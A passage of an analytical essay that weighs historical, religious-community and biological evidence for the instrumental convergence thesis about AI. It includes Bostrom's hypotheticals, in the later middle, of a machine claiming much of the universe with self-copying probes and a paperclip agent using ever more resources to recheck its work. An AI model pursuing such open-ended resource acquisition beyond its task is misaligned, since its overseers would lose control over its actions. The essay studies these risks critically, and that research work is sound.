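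Turchin and colleagues also tested whether the pattern found in some regions held in others. For each region, they worked out how the characteristics were related in all the other regions and used the result to predict the one left out. Their accuracy measure is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America, 0.74 for South America, 0.53 for Europe and only 0.08 for Southeast Asia, where they had eight polities to predict.

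The American results matter most here because societies there developed without contact with Eurasia until a few centuries ago. Recent borrowing cannot explain why the same features went together on both sides of the Atlantic. It also cannot explain farming, which began separately in about a dozen regions according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, or writing, which people invented independently in western Eurasia, East Asia and Mesoamerica. Galton's objection therefore has a fairly good answer in these cases.

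However, these are measurements of social complexity, and they cover technology mainly through infrastructure, writing and money. They also stop before railways had spread everywhere and well before nuclear weapons. Finding that features go together does not show that every society acquires them. Complexity mostly increased over time, but with long periods of little change and some steep falls.

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) studied what made societies more complex, using data on 373 societies in 35 places. They tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes, including irrigation, markets, class divisions and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, to see which best predicted a society's size, hierarchy and government a century later. The best models combined farming with military technology, above all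 iron weapons and cavalry, while the other candidates had weak or inconsistent effects. The role of military technology makes competition between societies a further explanation of their convergence.

Belief in punishing gods was one of those other candidates, and it hardly helped predict which societies became large and well organised. If final goals determined that outcome, one would expect a society's religion to be a better predictor. A defender of the convergence thesis can therefore fairly count this as a case in which differences of belief made little difference. But believers and non-believers were equally liable to hunger and invasion, so anyone who attributes the outcome to shared human drives would have predicted the same result.

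The 2022 study also contains an instance of Galton's problem. People on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, and Turchin and colleagues say that nobody else did so independently. Every later cavalry force derives from that one invention, so counting cavalry in forty empires as forty discoveries would repeat Tylor's mistake. *Rise of the war machines*, an earlier study from the same project, likewise found that a place's military technology depended on world population, its connections to other places and the spread of iron and riding, not on features of the individual state.

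Still, borrowed technology is better evidence than borrowed etiquette. Children grow up with their people's rules about in-laws and rarely weigh them against alternatives. The Comanche took up the horse after Spaniards brought it to North America, and by the eighteenth century they dominated the southern plains. Kamehameha I used newly arrived Western weapons to bring all of Hawaii under his rule. Neither the Comanche nor the Hawaiians invented what they used, but they had to find it useful for their own purposes. Each adoption is therefore to some extent a new test of whether a tool is useful, though not of whether people would have invented it.

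Convergence was also incomplete, though the tendency was strong. Of 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, 23% had no state larger than 100,000 square kilometres before 1500. Where such states did appear, they most often came about two thousand years after farming. Together, the two studies are good evidence that human societies tend to develop along similar lines, and that copying is only part of the reason.

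### A cause that never varies

Suppose researchers solved Galton's problem completely and found fifty societies that had never copied from one another and had no common ancestor more recent than the first modern humans. If the evidence for shared drives is right, the people in all fifty would still fear death and want respect.

To estimate the effect of a cause, a researcher compares cases that have more of it with cases that have less. In the simplest regression, the estimated effect is

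effect = covariance of cause and outcome ÷ variance of the cause

where the variance measures how much the cause differs from case to case. Latitude differs between societies, so a researcher can estimate what latitude does. The presence of a fear of death does not differ at all. Its variance is zero, and dividing by zero gives no answer. Adding another thousand human societies would leave the variance at zero.

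Drives can differ in strength between societies even if they are present in all of them. National averages for the status motive differed widely in the forty-two-country survey, and a researcher could check whether countries with stronger status motives took up new technology faster. But this would measure the effect of having somewhat more or less of a drive, and AI systems may have none. Similarly, a gardener who gives some plants three litres of water a week and others five can learn whether the extra water helps, but not what happens to a plant without water, let alone to something that isn't a plant.

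The corrections for Galton's problem also leave shared psychology out, and rightly so given their purpose. Claessens and his co-authors measured how closely two languages are related with a family tree of all the world's languages, whose root stands for the common origin of humanity. The proximity of two languages is

s = (R − A) / R

where R is the length of the longest path leading to the root of the tree and A is the length of the longest path leading to the pair's most recent common ancestor. For two dialects that split recently, A is small and s is close to 1. If two languages have no common ancestor below the root, A equals R and s is 0, so the model treats the people who speak them as culturally unrelated. For comparing nations this is sensible, because whatever all humans have in common cannot explain why one nation is richer than another. But it means that two societies can count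 as entirely unrelated while sharing every evolved drive on Brown's list.

The Seshat predictions have the same limit. When the researchers set North America aside and predicted it from everywhere else, they were testing whether a pattern found on some continents held on another. A comparable test for the convergence thesis would set aside a whole kind of mind and predict its behaviour from the others. Nobody can do that with historical records, since only one kind of mind has left any. (Biologists face a parallel difficulty about life elsewhere, because all known organisms descend from a common ancestor.)

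### A worked example with invented probabilities

The record still rules some things out. Consider three hypotheses about technology:

- **Any-goal:** technology serves almost any final goal.
- **Human-drives:** technology attracts agents with drives like ours, and few others.
- **Few-goals:** technology serves few goals, even among humans.

Suppose the probability that human societies converge on much the same technologies is 0.9 if the any-goal hypothesis is true, 0.85 if the human-drives hypothesis is true, and 0.2 if the few-goals hypothesis is true. These numbers are only illustrative. The human-drives figure is slightly lower than the any-goal figure because, if technology depended on particular drives, a culture that suppressed those drives might have done without it.

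Convergence is 4.5 times as probable under any-goal as under few-goals (0.9 / 0.2), so observing it is substantial evidence for any-goal over few-goals. The likelihood ratio between any-goal and human-drives is only about 1.06 (0.9 / 0.85), so observing convergence barely helps to distinguish them. The table shows how the observation changes the beliefs of a person who began by thinking all three hypotheses equally likely. Each updated figure is the starting belief multiplied by the probability of convergence under that hypothesis, then rescaled so that the three add up to 100%.

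| Hypothesis | Probability of convergence | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-goal | 0.90 | 33% | 46% |
| Human-drives | 0.85 | 33% | 44% |
| Few-goals | 0.20 | 33% | 10% |

The any-goal hypothesis has risen from 33% to 46%, almost entirely because the few-goals hypothesis became less likely. The human-drives hypothesis rose almost as much, so the evidence barely favors instrumental convergence over human drives. Someone who had already dismissed few-goals, and was evenly divided between the other two, would move from 50% to about 51% on any-goal.

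Rejecting the few-goals hypothesis is a significant result. People with different gods and different ideas of a good life mostly wanted similar tools, which one might not have guessed before looking at the history. Anyone who thinks technology is a peculiarly Western or modern preoccupation has to explain this. But the disagreement about AI is between the any-goal and human-drives hypotheses.

The figure most open to challenge is 0.85. People who think human ideologies are diverse enough to be informative would call it much too high. If religious and political ideals can override hunger and fear, then on the human-drives hypothesis many societies should have developed in other directions, and it is surprising that they didn't. Lowering the figure to 0.6 makes the ratio 1.5, which takes an evenly divided person to 60%. At 0.45 the ratio is 2. The disagreement is about how often ideals have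 displaced the drives across a whole society for long enough to affect what it built. Occasional martyrs don't establish that, because a society with some martyrs still has to feed everyone else. Surveys of what people in different countries value make a figure near 0.85 easier to defend than one near 0.45, but they cover only a few decades and provide little evidence about the most unusual groups.

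The small ratio of 1.06 in favour of any-goal over human-drives should not be multiplied by itself once for each society that adopted technology. Doing so would give a ratio of about 1.8 for ten societies and absurd odds of about 19 billion to one for Seshat's 414. The probabilities in the example already describe the whole pattern of convergence, so multiplying them counts the same evidence again. Even if they described a single society, multiplying would be legitimate only if the societies were independent of one another, assuming a given hypothesis is true.

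On the human-drives hypothesis, the societies are plainly not independent. Suppose the remaining 0.15 of doubt is entirely about whether human drives are the sort that lead to technology. The first society to take up technology resolves that doubt for all the others, since they consist of humans too. The probability that all ten societies converge is then still 0.85. Treating them as independent would give 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 0.2, which would make the human-drives hypothesis look doubtful even though it had predicted the outcome well. If the 0.1 of doubt on the any-goal hypothesis is also about something all societies share, the ratio after ten societies is 1.06, the same as after one.

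### How many cases the human record is worth

Statisticians express this loss of information with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as a given set of related ones.

Suppose we surveyed civilisations built by many kinds of mind and scored each on how far it developed its technology. Scores would vary among civilisations built by the same kind of mind, and average scores would vary between kinds. Let r be the share of the total variation that lies between kinds. If r is 0, the kind of mind makes no difference to the score, and human civilisations are as good a sample as any other. If r is 1, all civilisations built by the same kind of mind get the same score.

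Now suppose the surveyor has scores for n human societies and nothing else. Averaging over more societies smooths out the differences among humans, which shrink in proportion to n. It does nothing to the difference between humans and other minds. As a fraction of the total variance, the uncertainty left in the average is

r + (1 − r) / n

whereas for n fully independent cases it would be 1 / n. Setting the two equal and solving for the number of independent cases gives

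effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.5, 30 human societies are equivalent to 30 / 15.5, or about 1.9, independent cases. As n grows, the result approaches 1 / r, so with r at 0.5 it stays below 2 however many societies are included. The table shows the results for other values of r, with 30 societies and with the 414 that Seshat had in 2018.

| Share of variation between kinds of mind (r) | 30 societies | 414 societies | Upper limit |
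|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.3 | 80.7 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a modest r makes most of the historical record redundant for this purpose. When r is 0.1, multiplying the number of societies by nearly fourteen adds about two effective cases. We still learn a great deal about humans from the extra societies, and r does not apply to questions about humans.

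The calculation makes two generous simplifications. It treats every pair of human societies as equally alike, so it ignores Galton's problem, which would lower the figures further. It also assumes that humans are roughly a random sample of the kinds of mind in question, though it is hard to say what a random sample of "all possible minds" would be.

The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows r, and we cannot estimate it from human history. To estimate how much of the variation lies between kinds of mind, we need scores from at least two kinds, and preferably many. The earlier estimate of how much status scores vary between countries was possible only because the survey covered dozens of countries. We could not have made it with data from Spain alone, however many Spaniards had answered. Likewise, with data from humans alone, we can measure how much human societies differ from one another,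 but that is only the variation within one kind of mind.

The two sides are also likely to disagree about r before they look at the evidence. Someone who believes that technology serves almost any goal expects different minds to end up with similar technology, and so expects r to be small, while someone who believes that technology depends on human drives expects r to be large. A sceptic who sets r at 0.5 and concludes that all of human history amounts to two cases has therefore assumed much of what was in dispute, as has an enthusiast who treats thirty societies as thirty cases. The formula is useful because it shows where the assumption enters and lets each side see how much of its confidence comes from it.

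One could try to estimate r indirectly, by reasoning about what tools do for agents with different goals or by observing nonhuman minds. Either would be a better use of effort than adding more human societies to the sample.

### Refusals and modest appetites

If human adoption of technology is weak evidence for convergence because it may reflect traits particular to humans, then human refusal is weak evidence against it for the same reason. People turn down useful tools out of habit, pride in an old skill, fear of what the neighbours would think, or because learning something new is tiring. An agent without these motives might adopt the same tools. A refusal is therefore about as likely if a tool is merely unattractive to humans as it is if the tool would be useless to most minds.

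If human societies had generally failed to converge on technology, that would have counted against the convergence thesis. On the worked example's invented numbers, this outcome has a probability of 0.1 under the any-goal hypothesis and 0.8 under few-goals, a ratio of eight to one against any-goal. But a defender could have replied with a hypothesis missing from the list, that technology serves almost any goal and some common human failing, such as timidity, keeps people from pursuing it. The human record alone could not have refuted that reply, just as the actual record cannot refute the human-drives hypothesis. In fact, critics can point to scattered refusals amid widespread adoption, which is roughly what we would expect on either the any-goal or the human-drives hypothesis.

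Bostrom gives a similar warning about resources. He traces much human accumulation to status and other social motives, but he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a superintelligent machine with no rivals to impress would have no reason to accumulate wealth. On that reasoning, the machine might be content with enough computing power to run its own mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world.

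Bostrom argues that the value of matter and energy depends on the available technology, and that with sufficiently advanced technology they could serve almost any goal. They would also become easy to acquire. Once a machine had built one probe that could copy itself, it could gradually claim a large part of the universe using only the resources needed for the first launch, so expansion might be worthwhile even if each additional star were worth very little to it. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant resources to calculate better ways of arranging that planet, or to defend it. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check and recheck that there really were 32 and that each met the specification, as long as checking had no downside and it had no better way to raise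 its expected success.

This argument depends on assumptions about competition and the effort expansion takes, not on evidence from human behaviour. The paperclip case requires an agent that will take any improvement in its chances, however tiny, and a real system might not be built that way. Bostrom himself says that agents that can't expand easily may often find it not worth the effort, and that the same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power. All humans so far have been in both positions. Human moderation, where it exists, could therefore reflect these constraints as much as modest desires, so it is a poor guide to how an agent would behave under neither constraint.

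The same social motives make human greed an equally poor guide to whether AI systems would accumulate resources. Bostrom mentions these motives only to set them aside.

People who refuse better technology are counterexamples to the claim that every intelligent agent seeks it, but Bostrom's thesis allows for exceptions. A refusal would be more informative if it came from people with unusual final goals who turned down a tool because it did nothing for those goals, rather than out of habit or timidity.

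## Human groups with unusual final goals

Some communities have organised their whole lives around goals that most people do not share. Their choices about technology test the convergence thesis better than those of a farmer who turns down a new plough out of habit. These choices are also the best evidence for the reply that human ideologies are diverse enough to be informative.

The strongest version of the reply starts from how deeply ideologies disagree about what is ultimately worth having. A Christian monk hopes for salvation, a Buddhist ascetic wants to stop craving anything, and a revolutionary may work for a society that will exist only after their death. A few thousand monks would barely affect the results of the surveys that found broad agreement between nations.

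The reply can also answer the objection that a cause present in every society has no variation to study. All people may fear death, but some groups act as if they did not, so the influence of this fear varies even if everyone has it. If people want technology mainly to provide for their children, a celibate community should care less about it. If they want it mainly to stay alive, people who are ready to die should care less. If the pursuit of technology hardly weakens as these motives weaken, that trend gives some reason to expect it in agents whose goals are further still from ordinary human ones, even if no human group has truly alien goals.

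### Monks with water mills

The Cistercian order became rich even though it renounced wealth. It began in France in 1098 as an attempt to follow the sixth-century Rule of St Benedict to the letter. Its monks could not marry or own property, so they had less reason than most people to want better tools for the sake of their children or their own comfort. *Pre-Reformation Roots of the Protestant Ethic* (Andersen, Bentzen and colleagues, 2015) describes early rules that told the monks to live by their own labour and forbade them to own mills, ovens, tithes or dependent peasants. The order also banned work it considered useless, such as decorating books.

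Yet the monasteries became centres of technology. According to the historian Jean Gimpel, whom Andersen and his co-authors cite, every monastery had a factory, often as large as its church, where water power crushed wheat, sieved flour, and helped to finish cloth and tan hides. The monks were skilled metalworkers and breeders of horses and cattle. They also farmed their land in compact blocks called granges, while most villagers still worked scattered strips. The ban on mills seems to have been meant to stop monks from living off other people's payments, so a mill that ground their own wheat did not necessarily break it. But the order's wealth conflicted with the poverty it professed.

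Several historians have suggested that Cistercian monks wanted machines to spend less time on manual work and more in prayer. If that is right, the Cistercians are a very good example of instrumental convergence, since they adopted water power for a goal unrelated to wealth. Their frugality would have helped, because people who consume little have more to invest.

However, celibate monks still had to eat and keep warm. An abbot who owned nothing could be proud of the size of his abbey, and monasteries could compete with one another as families do. Hired labourers and lay brothers, who followed a less demanding version of the monks' life, also did much of the work. The vows weakened the wish for children and private property, but they did not reduce hunger, and they perhaps turned the desire for status towards the monastery.

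Andersen and colleagues also looked for long-run economic effects by comparing 40 English counties between 1377 and 1801. They used population growth as a stand-in for productivity growth, because more productive areas generally supported more people in that period. Counties where Cistercian monasteries made up a larger share of religious houses grew faster. The monks might have chosen promising places, so the researchers also used the presence of royal forests, which Cistercians liked to settle in or near, to predict which counties would have monasteries. They estimated this way that population density grew by about 0.5 log points more in a county with at least one Cistercian monastery than in a county with none. That would leave the county with about 65% more people by 1801 than it would otherwise have had.

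This result is weaker evidence about monks than it seems. In 1600, some sixty years after Henry VIII closed the monasteries, counties that once had Cistercians averaged 32 people per square kilometre and the others 31. By 1801 the averages were 64 and 53. Andersen and his co-authors think this timing fits the spread of a work ethic better than the spread of machines, although they cannot rule out technology. In their model, the work ethic spreads because hard-working families earn more and therefore raise more children. The growth came from lay families with the usual drives, so it is not evidence about what people without those drives would do.

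The researchers found no such effect for the Benedictines, the Augustinians or two other orders, whose members were also celibate, so religious vows in general did not cause it. The evidence relevant to the convergence thesis comes from historians' descriptions of the Cistercians' own mills and estates, and the regressions add little to it.

### The Shakers and their neighbours

Figures are available for both the Shakers and their neighbors. The Shakers were a Christian sect that moved from England to America in 1774. They were celibate pacifists who held their property in common, and the 1850 census counted 3,842 of them in 21 communities. Members received the same food and lodging however hard they worked. With no children to provide for and no pay to increase, they lacked two common reasons for wanting to produce more.

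*Productivity of a Commune* (Cosgel and Murray, 1997) compares the Shaker workshops and farms recorded in four American censuses with other producers picked at random from the same townships.

| | 1850 | 1860 | 1870 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops: revenue per dollar of cost, Shakers | 1.35 | 1.26 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| Shops: revenue per dollar of cost, neighbours | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
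| Shops: capital per worker, Shakers | $577 | $915 | $1,445 | $581 |
| Shops: capital per worker, neighbours | $754 | $665 | $847 | $867 |
| Farms: revenue per dollar of cost, Shakers | 3.42 | 3.41 | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| Farms: revenue per dollar of cost, neighbours | 3.43 | 3.05 | 2.53 | 2.72 |

The small differences in revenue and in capital per worker between Shaker workshops and neighbouring businesses could have been due to chance. The Shakers equipped their workers about as well as those businesses did, although they had renounced the usual reasons for being in business. Their farms kept up with neighbouring farms until 1860 and then fell behind. Cosgel and Murray attribute this to the amount of capital on Shaker farms, which by then was nine or ten times their neighbours', and not to common ownership. Membership was also falling sharply, and the Shakers had to hire outsiders for seasonal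 work.

The average Shaker farm had 870 acres in 1850, five times the size of neighbouring farms. But the communal "family" that worked it could include more than a hundred people, so the size of the farms doesn't show that the Shakers wanted to accumulate land.

The Shakers were also inventive. *How the Shakers Improved These 4 Everyday Objects* (Yuko, 2025) describes a vise from about 1800 for making flat brooms, a tool for cutting paper seed packets, and a washing machine that they patented in 1858 and sold to hotels and prisons. One community filled nearly a million seed packets between 1834 and 1840. The Huntington's *Object Story* reports that the Shakers made 77,000 oval wooden boxes between 1822 and 1865, using water wheels and the circular saw. The popular story that a Shaker woman invented that saw is doubtful because, as Mills Archive's *Tabitha Babbitt* (2020) acknowledges, it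 rests on Shaker lore.

The Shakers were enthusiastic about saving labour even though they valued it for religious reasons. Their founder, Ann Lee, is supposed to have told them to put their hands to work and their hearts to God. People who wanted only to work would have had no use for a washing machine. The Shakers evidently also wanted clean clothes for a hundred people without spending all week on them, and they reasoned about means and ends in the ordinary way.

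It is harder to say how unusual the Shakers' goals were in practice. According to the Mills Archive, Shaker beliefs prohibited patents because inventions should be shared, yet the Shakers took out several. Murray and Cosgel (1997) point out in *Responding to Price Signals in Communal Agriculture* that the Shakers also held up self-sufficiency as an ideal while choosing carefully what to buy and sell in outside markets. If a group acts on more ordinary goals than the ones it professes, its use of ordinary tools is weaker evidence that agents with unusual goals would converge on the same technology.

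The Shakers had no children, so they also needed converts, who brought the skills and habits of the society they had left. *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel, 2021) reports that Shakers in the eastern and western states farmed more like their neighbours than like each other. This looks like Galton's problem again, since the Shakers seem to have borrowed their methods from the people around them. A defender of convergence could instead argue that soil and markets determined how the Shakers farmed and their theology made little difference, so the best methods did not depend much on the farmer's final goal. Both readings are probably partly true.

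The Huntington contrasts the Shakers with the Amish, who have adopted few new technologies since the 1700s. The contrast was weaker in the nineteenth century. In *Religious Culture and Economic Performance*, Cosgel (1993) used census records to show that Amish farmers did not resist technological change between 1850 and 1880. They did invest differently from other farmers to preserve their religious culture, and this affected how well their farms performed.

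An Amish farmer who rejects a machine because it would weaken the ties of his community is judging it by his own final goal, as an agent should under Bostrom's account of technological perfection. Keeping a way of life intact is a fairly common human goal, and it can make many technologies unattractive. The Amish therefore fit the careful form of the thesis, but they also suggest that it may have many exceptions.

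### Companies

Corporations, such as the businesses next door to the Shakers, might also count as agents with unusual goals. A corporation has a formal objective, usually profit, that no person was born with, and it has no body to feed and no fear of death. Yet corporations show some of the effects that instrumental convergence predicts, as Krakovna remarked.

Profit, however, is a poor example of an unusual final goal. Shareholders want money because it buys things people want, so a company that pursues profit is collecting resources to serve human drives. Its managers and staff have drives of their own, since a larger company can mean larger salaries and more prestige. Competition also removes companies that fail to cover their costs, so the survivors would look acquisitive even if nobody in them had reasoned about survival. Nor do companies accumulate without limit. Many return money to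 shareholders when they have no profitable use for it, which serves their formal objective.

Hospitals, universities and charities make better test cases, because their official purposes differ more from one another. They too buy computers and keep money in reserve. A hospital has a sound instrumental reason to save, because without reserves it may have to close in a bad year and would then treat nobody. But hospitals, like banks, are run by humans who want to keep their jobs. Giving an organisation a different official purpose does not change its members' drives.

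Shaker workshops had a different official objective and system of pay from ordinary workshops, but their locations and product markets were much the same. Both kinds of workshop had about the same amount of equipment per worker. This is modest evidence that the choice of tools does not depend on whether an organisation exists to make money or to serve God. However, workers in both needed to eat, so the comparison cannot show what an organisation would do if its members had no such need.

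### People who keep almost nothing

The Cistercians and the Shakers gave up private wealth but owned a great deal in common. Other ascetics have given up nearly everything. Monks of the Digambara branch of Jainism go naked and own little more than a whisk for brushing insects out of their path and a gourd for water. Hermits in several religions have lived in caves and relied on what visitors brought them. These stricter ascetics weakened the drives for comfort, offspring and possessions together, and they did not build water mills as the Cistercians did.

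For an ascetic whose final goal is to be free of desire, more possessions are an obstacle. Ascetics like this are the clearest human evidence that the usefulness of resources depends on the goal. A defender of convergence can fairly reply that such goals are rare, and that a goal about one's own state of mind requires less from the outside world than most goals do. This reply is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about which goals are typical, and we cannot make that judgement from the history of ascetics.

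The ascetics' poverty has other possible explanations. Many ascetics live on alms from farmers who use ploughs and barns, so they still depend on technology, and they might use tools themselves if they had to grow their own food. Poverty can also win admiration, so an ascetic may have given up wealth without giving up status.

Groups whose goals led them to refuse property or technology are likely to be missing from the evidence. An abbey with estates leaves account books and stone walls, while a hermit leaves almost nothing unless an admirer writes his life. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred religious communities accumulated property and a hundred refused it, and that records survive for half of the first group but only 5% of the second. A historian would find fifty rich communities and five poor ones, and might conclude that about nine in ten had accumulated property, when the true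 share was half. This bias favours the convergence thesis, because the communities historians can study in detail are mostly those that pursued technology and resources.

### Fighters who put a cause above their families

Fear of death is the drive that most needs testing, because it is such a plausible reason for wanting weapons, walls and medicine. The anthropologist Scott Atran and his colleagues have spent years studying people who seem to have overcome it, whom they call "devoted actors". These people hold some value sacred, meaning they refuse to trade it for money or other benefits, and feel that their own identity has merged with that of a group.

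Gómez and Atran (2017), in *The devoted actor's will to fight*, report interviews with 56 fighters on the front line against the Islamic State in northern Iraq. More than half had been wounded in battle. Each fighter saw a screen with a small circle representing himself between two large circles, one for a group he felt part of and one for a value he held sacred. He had to drag the small circle to one of the large ones. Of the fighters, 59% chose at least one value, such as an independent Kurdistan, over their own families. In an online study of 545 people in Spain, more than 77% chose the family.

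Fighters who put the value first also said they would accept more extreme sacrifices for it, on a scale that included dying and letting their families suffer. Their willingness rose with how far they thought their side exceeded the Islamic State in conviction, but a perceived advantage in manpower and firepower made no reliable difference.

The sample is small, and dragging a circle is very different from abandoning one's children. But the participants had risked their lives, and the wounded expressed more willingness to make sacrifices than the others. So it seems that devotion to a cause can outweigh both fear of death and attachment to kin.

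Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, recalls that captured Islamic State fighters and members of the PKK, a Kurdish Marxist movement, threw down researchers' tablets and declared material strength irrelevant. Atran adds that since the Second World War, committed insurgents have prevailed against states with four to ten times their resources. If people who do not fear death have little use for technology, we would expect to see that in movements like these.

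The Islamic State instead manufactured its own weapons. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, found evidence near Mosul that the group made weapons on an industrial scale, with output in the tens of thousands. Its teams visited at least six production sites, one of its staff told von Hein in *'IS' weapons production unprecedented*. The sites made rockets and large numbers of mortar bombs. In a planning document quoted by HSToday, the author calls for local factories to make arms and food so that the group would not depend on arms dealers who could cut off its supplies. The group also set up a central authority to standardise its weapons and check their quality.

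The document contains very explicit instrumental reasoning, and the final goal behind it was a religious state for which many of the movement's members were ready to die. People who are willing to die for a goal still want it to succeed, just as a suicide attacker wants the bomb to work. The case is therefore good evidence that an army can want technology even if its members don't want above all to stay alive.

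The movement's case is weaker evidence about an agent without human drives, partly because its planners may not have been the people most willing to die. Atran says the devoted-actor framework does not try to model leaders' strategy. The movement was also at war, so it had reason to arm itself whatever it believed.

These fighters also still wanted other people's respect. Atran's explanation of their devotion draws on a psychological theory that people need their social worth affirmed, which is close to the status motive that Anderson and colleagues describe. He has also written that people almost never die for a cause alone, but for one another as well. Courage in front of comrades may be an evolved drive strong enough to overcome the fear of death, in which case the fighters replaced one human motive with another.

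Many religious fighters also expect to live on after death, as monks do. Someone who believes in paradise may want to survive as much as anyone else and differ only about how. This explains the PKK less well, because its members are avowedly secular. According to Atran, they were the only group whose willingness to sacrifice matched that of the Islamic State's fighters. Belief in an afterlife is therefore not necessary for this sort of devotion.

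### Whether people have to learn to fear death

The argument so far assumes that fear of death is an evolved drive. Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who writes about neuroscience and AI, disputes this. He developed his view in a long exchange on the forum LessWrong with Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safer. Byrnes later set out their differences in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*.

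Byrnes had used staying alive as an example of something a person might want either because evolution built in the desire or because being alive is useful. Cannell replied that it was a bad example, because avoiding death is mostly a learned instrumental goal. Babies have no concept of death and need constant supervision so they don't accidentally kill themselves. In Cannell's view, they are born with a few specific fears, such as of heights, and a general drive towards curiosity and "empowerment", meaning control over what happens to them and a wide choice of future options. Once they understand death, they recognise it as the loss of every option. Byrnes largely conceded the point and said he should have used bodily injury, since pain is plainly innate.

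Byrnes and Cannell disagreed about social motives. Byrnes argued that status-seeking, revenge and guilt come from specific circuits that evolution built. He said people feel a burning desire for revenge, sometimes at the expense of everything else they want, rather than working out that it would be useful. Cannell thought that status-seeking grows out of the general drive, because a child soon discovers how much depends on what its parents think. Byrnes answered that if people wanted status only because it is useful, the strength of that desire would not vary so much in ways that seem to depend on genes rather than intelligence. Cannell replied that genes could produce those differences indirectly, for example by making some children more curious and others more concerned with control.

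Byrnes pointed out that the strength of social drives varies enormously among autistic people, sociopaths and people who are neither, yet people in all of these groups can be clever and achieve difficult things. He concluded that an AI system could invent a better solar cell without having anything like a desire for revenge. This supports the diversity reply because it suggests that skill with technology does not depend on a standard set of social motives. But the convergence thesis is about whether AI systems would want such technology, which is a separate question from whether they could invent it.

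If Cannell is right about death, the argument from shared drives seems to lose its best example but gain another shared drive. People everywhere would avoid death because they had worked out that staying alive is useful, which would be instrumental convergence. His theory also implies that everyone, including the monks and the insurgents, is born with a drive for control and options. A species with that drive would take to technology whatever its members came to believe about God or justice. The drive would explain the spread of technology even more directly than fear of death does, and human history would be no better as evidence of what agents do without it.

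Cannell answers this with an argument from machine learning, not from history. He thinks any AI system that can learn in a complicated environment will need a similar drive, because the real world seldom provides a clear reward and a learner needs some other reason to explore. If so, capable AI systems would share the human trait that matters most for technology. Byrnes doubts that a separate drive for empowerment is necessary, since a curious agent could discover the value of options by reasoning. He also points out that what counts as empowering depends on the circumstances. Lock picks may be useful in a city but are only extra weight on a mountain, and a newborn cannot judge what will be useful.

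### Extending the trend beyond people

These cases support part of the diversity reply. Celibate communities kept improving their tools, and a movement whose fighters accepted death built factories. Anyone who explains technology by a single drive, such as the wish to provide for children or the fear of dying, has to account for these groups. The ascetics who kept almost nothing are evidence against the diversity reply, but they are probably a small minority and relied on the labour of others.

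How far the trend extends depends on how close the groups came to losing a drive altogether. Suppose a researcher could score groups from 0 to 1 on the strength of some drive, with 1 for its ordinary strength and 0 for its absence, and could also score how keenly each group pursued technology. The researcher then draws the best straight line through the points. The standard error of the line's height at a drive strength of x is

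s × √(1/n + (x − m)² / D)

where n is the number of groups, m is their average drive strength, D is the sum of their squared distances from that average, and s is the typical scatter of the groups around the line.

If five groups have the drive at full strength and five have reduced it to 0.8, the error is about 0.3s in the middle of the data and about 2.9s at zero, where an AI system without the drive would be. If the second five had reduced the drive to 0.2, the error at zero would be only about 0.6s. A few groups that had almost lost a drive would therefore be more informative than many groups that had only restrained it. Nobody can assign the Cistercians a real score, but they gave up marriage and still worried about the harvest, so they were probably closer to 0.8 than to 0.2 on most of the drives that matter.

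The formula also assumes that the relation is linear down to zero, which is doubtful because each group weakened only some drives. The Shakers gave up children and private gain, but they still had to eat and wash. The fighters in Iraq were prepared to give up life and family, but they cared intensely about honour and comrades. Any one of the remaining drives might be enough to make better tools attractive.

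Human groups with unusual final goals have usually lacked only one or two ordinary human drives, while an AI system with an arbitrary goal might have none of them. The remaining drives can sustain the pursuit of technology, just as a town with two power lines keeps its lights on when either line is switched off. These cases therefore don't show that the pursuit would continue if all the drives were absent. Ascetics came closest to lacking several at once, and their pursuit of technology did decline.

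Human history is also a weaker test for goals that differ greatly from human ones. Cannell argued that people learn their long-term values from their culture, so truly alien values would require an alien cultural history. Byrnes partly accepted that billions of people hold such varied explicit goals that few others would lie far outside the range. But he doubted that anyone in history had adopted the goal of filling the universe with paperclips, and he thought people could build a machine with that goal. A developer might, for instance, reward a system whenever a bank balance went up, which is unlike anything evolution rewarded.

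Human history is fairly good evidence of convergence on technology within the range of goals that organised groups have pursued. If an AI system had the aims of a hospital or a missionary society, we could reasonably expect it to find computers and money useful, because human organisations with those aims do. That expectation would be weaker for a goal that no community has ever tried to live by, and would rest mostly on an argument about what tools can do.

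In the earlier worked example, 0.85 was the probability that human societies would converge on technology even if it attracted only creatures with drives like ours. These groups justify lowering that figure, but not by much. Every group that pursued technology still had at least one strong human reason to want it, and the people in all of the groups, including the hermits, would starve if nobody grew food.

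## Other species and the question of alien intelligence

Monks, Shakers and insurgents were all human, so a better test of the convergence thesis would use minds with separate origins. The closest available evidence comes from other species, in which similar forms have evolved repeatedly. Biologists have argued for decades about what those repetitions show. Their way of judging evidence carries over well to human history, but other species are less useful for studying arbitrary goals than one might hope.

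### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to an early point and letting it run again. He thought the outcome would be utterly different. Many strange animals lived in the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, and Gould believed that no biologist watching at the time could have picked out the lineages that would survive. If others had survived, their descendants would have filled the world, and he doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would have evolved. Biologists call this sensitivity to unrepeated events contingency.

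Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, came to nearly the opposite view. He relied on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar forms. Ichthyosaurs were reptiles and dolphins are mammals, yet both evolved flippers. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, quote his summary that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". He thinks that only a few designs work well in a given environment, and that lineages keep arriving at them.

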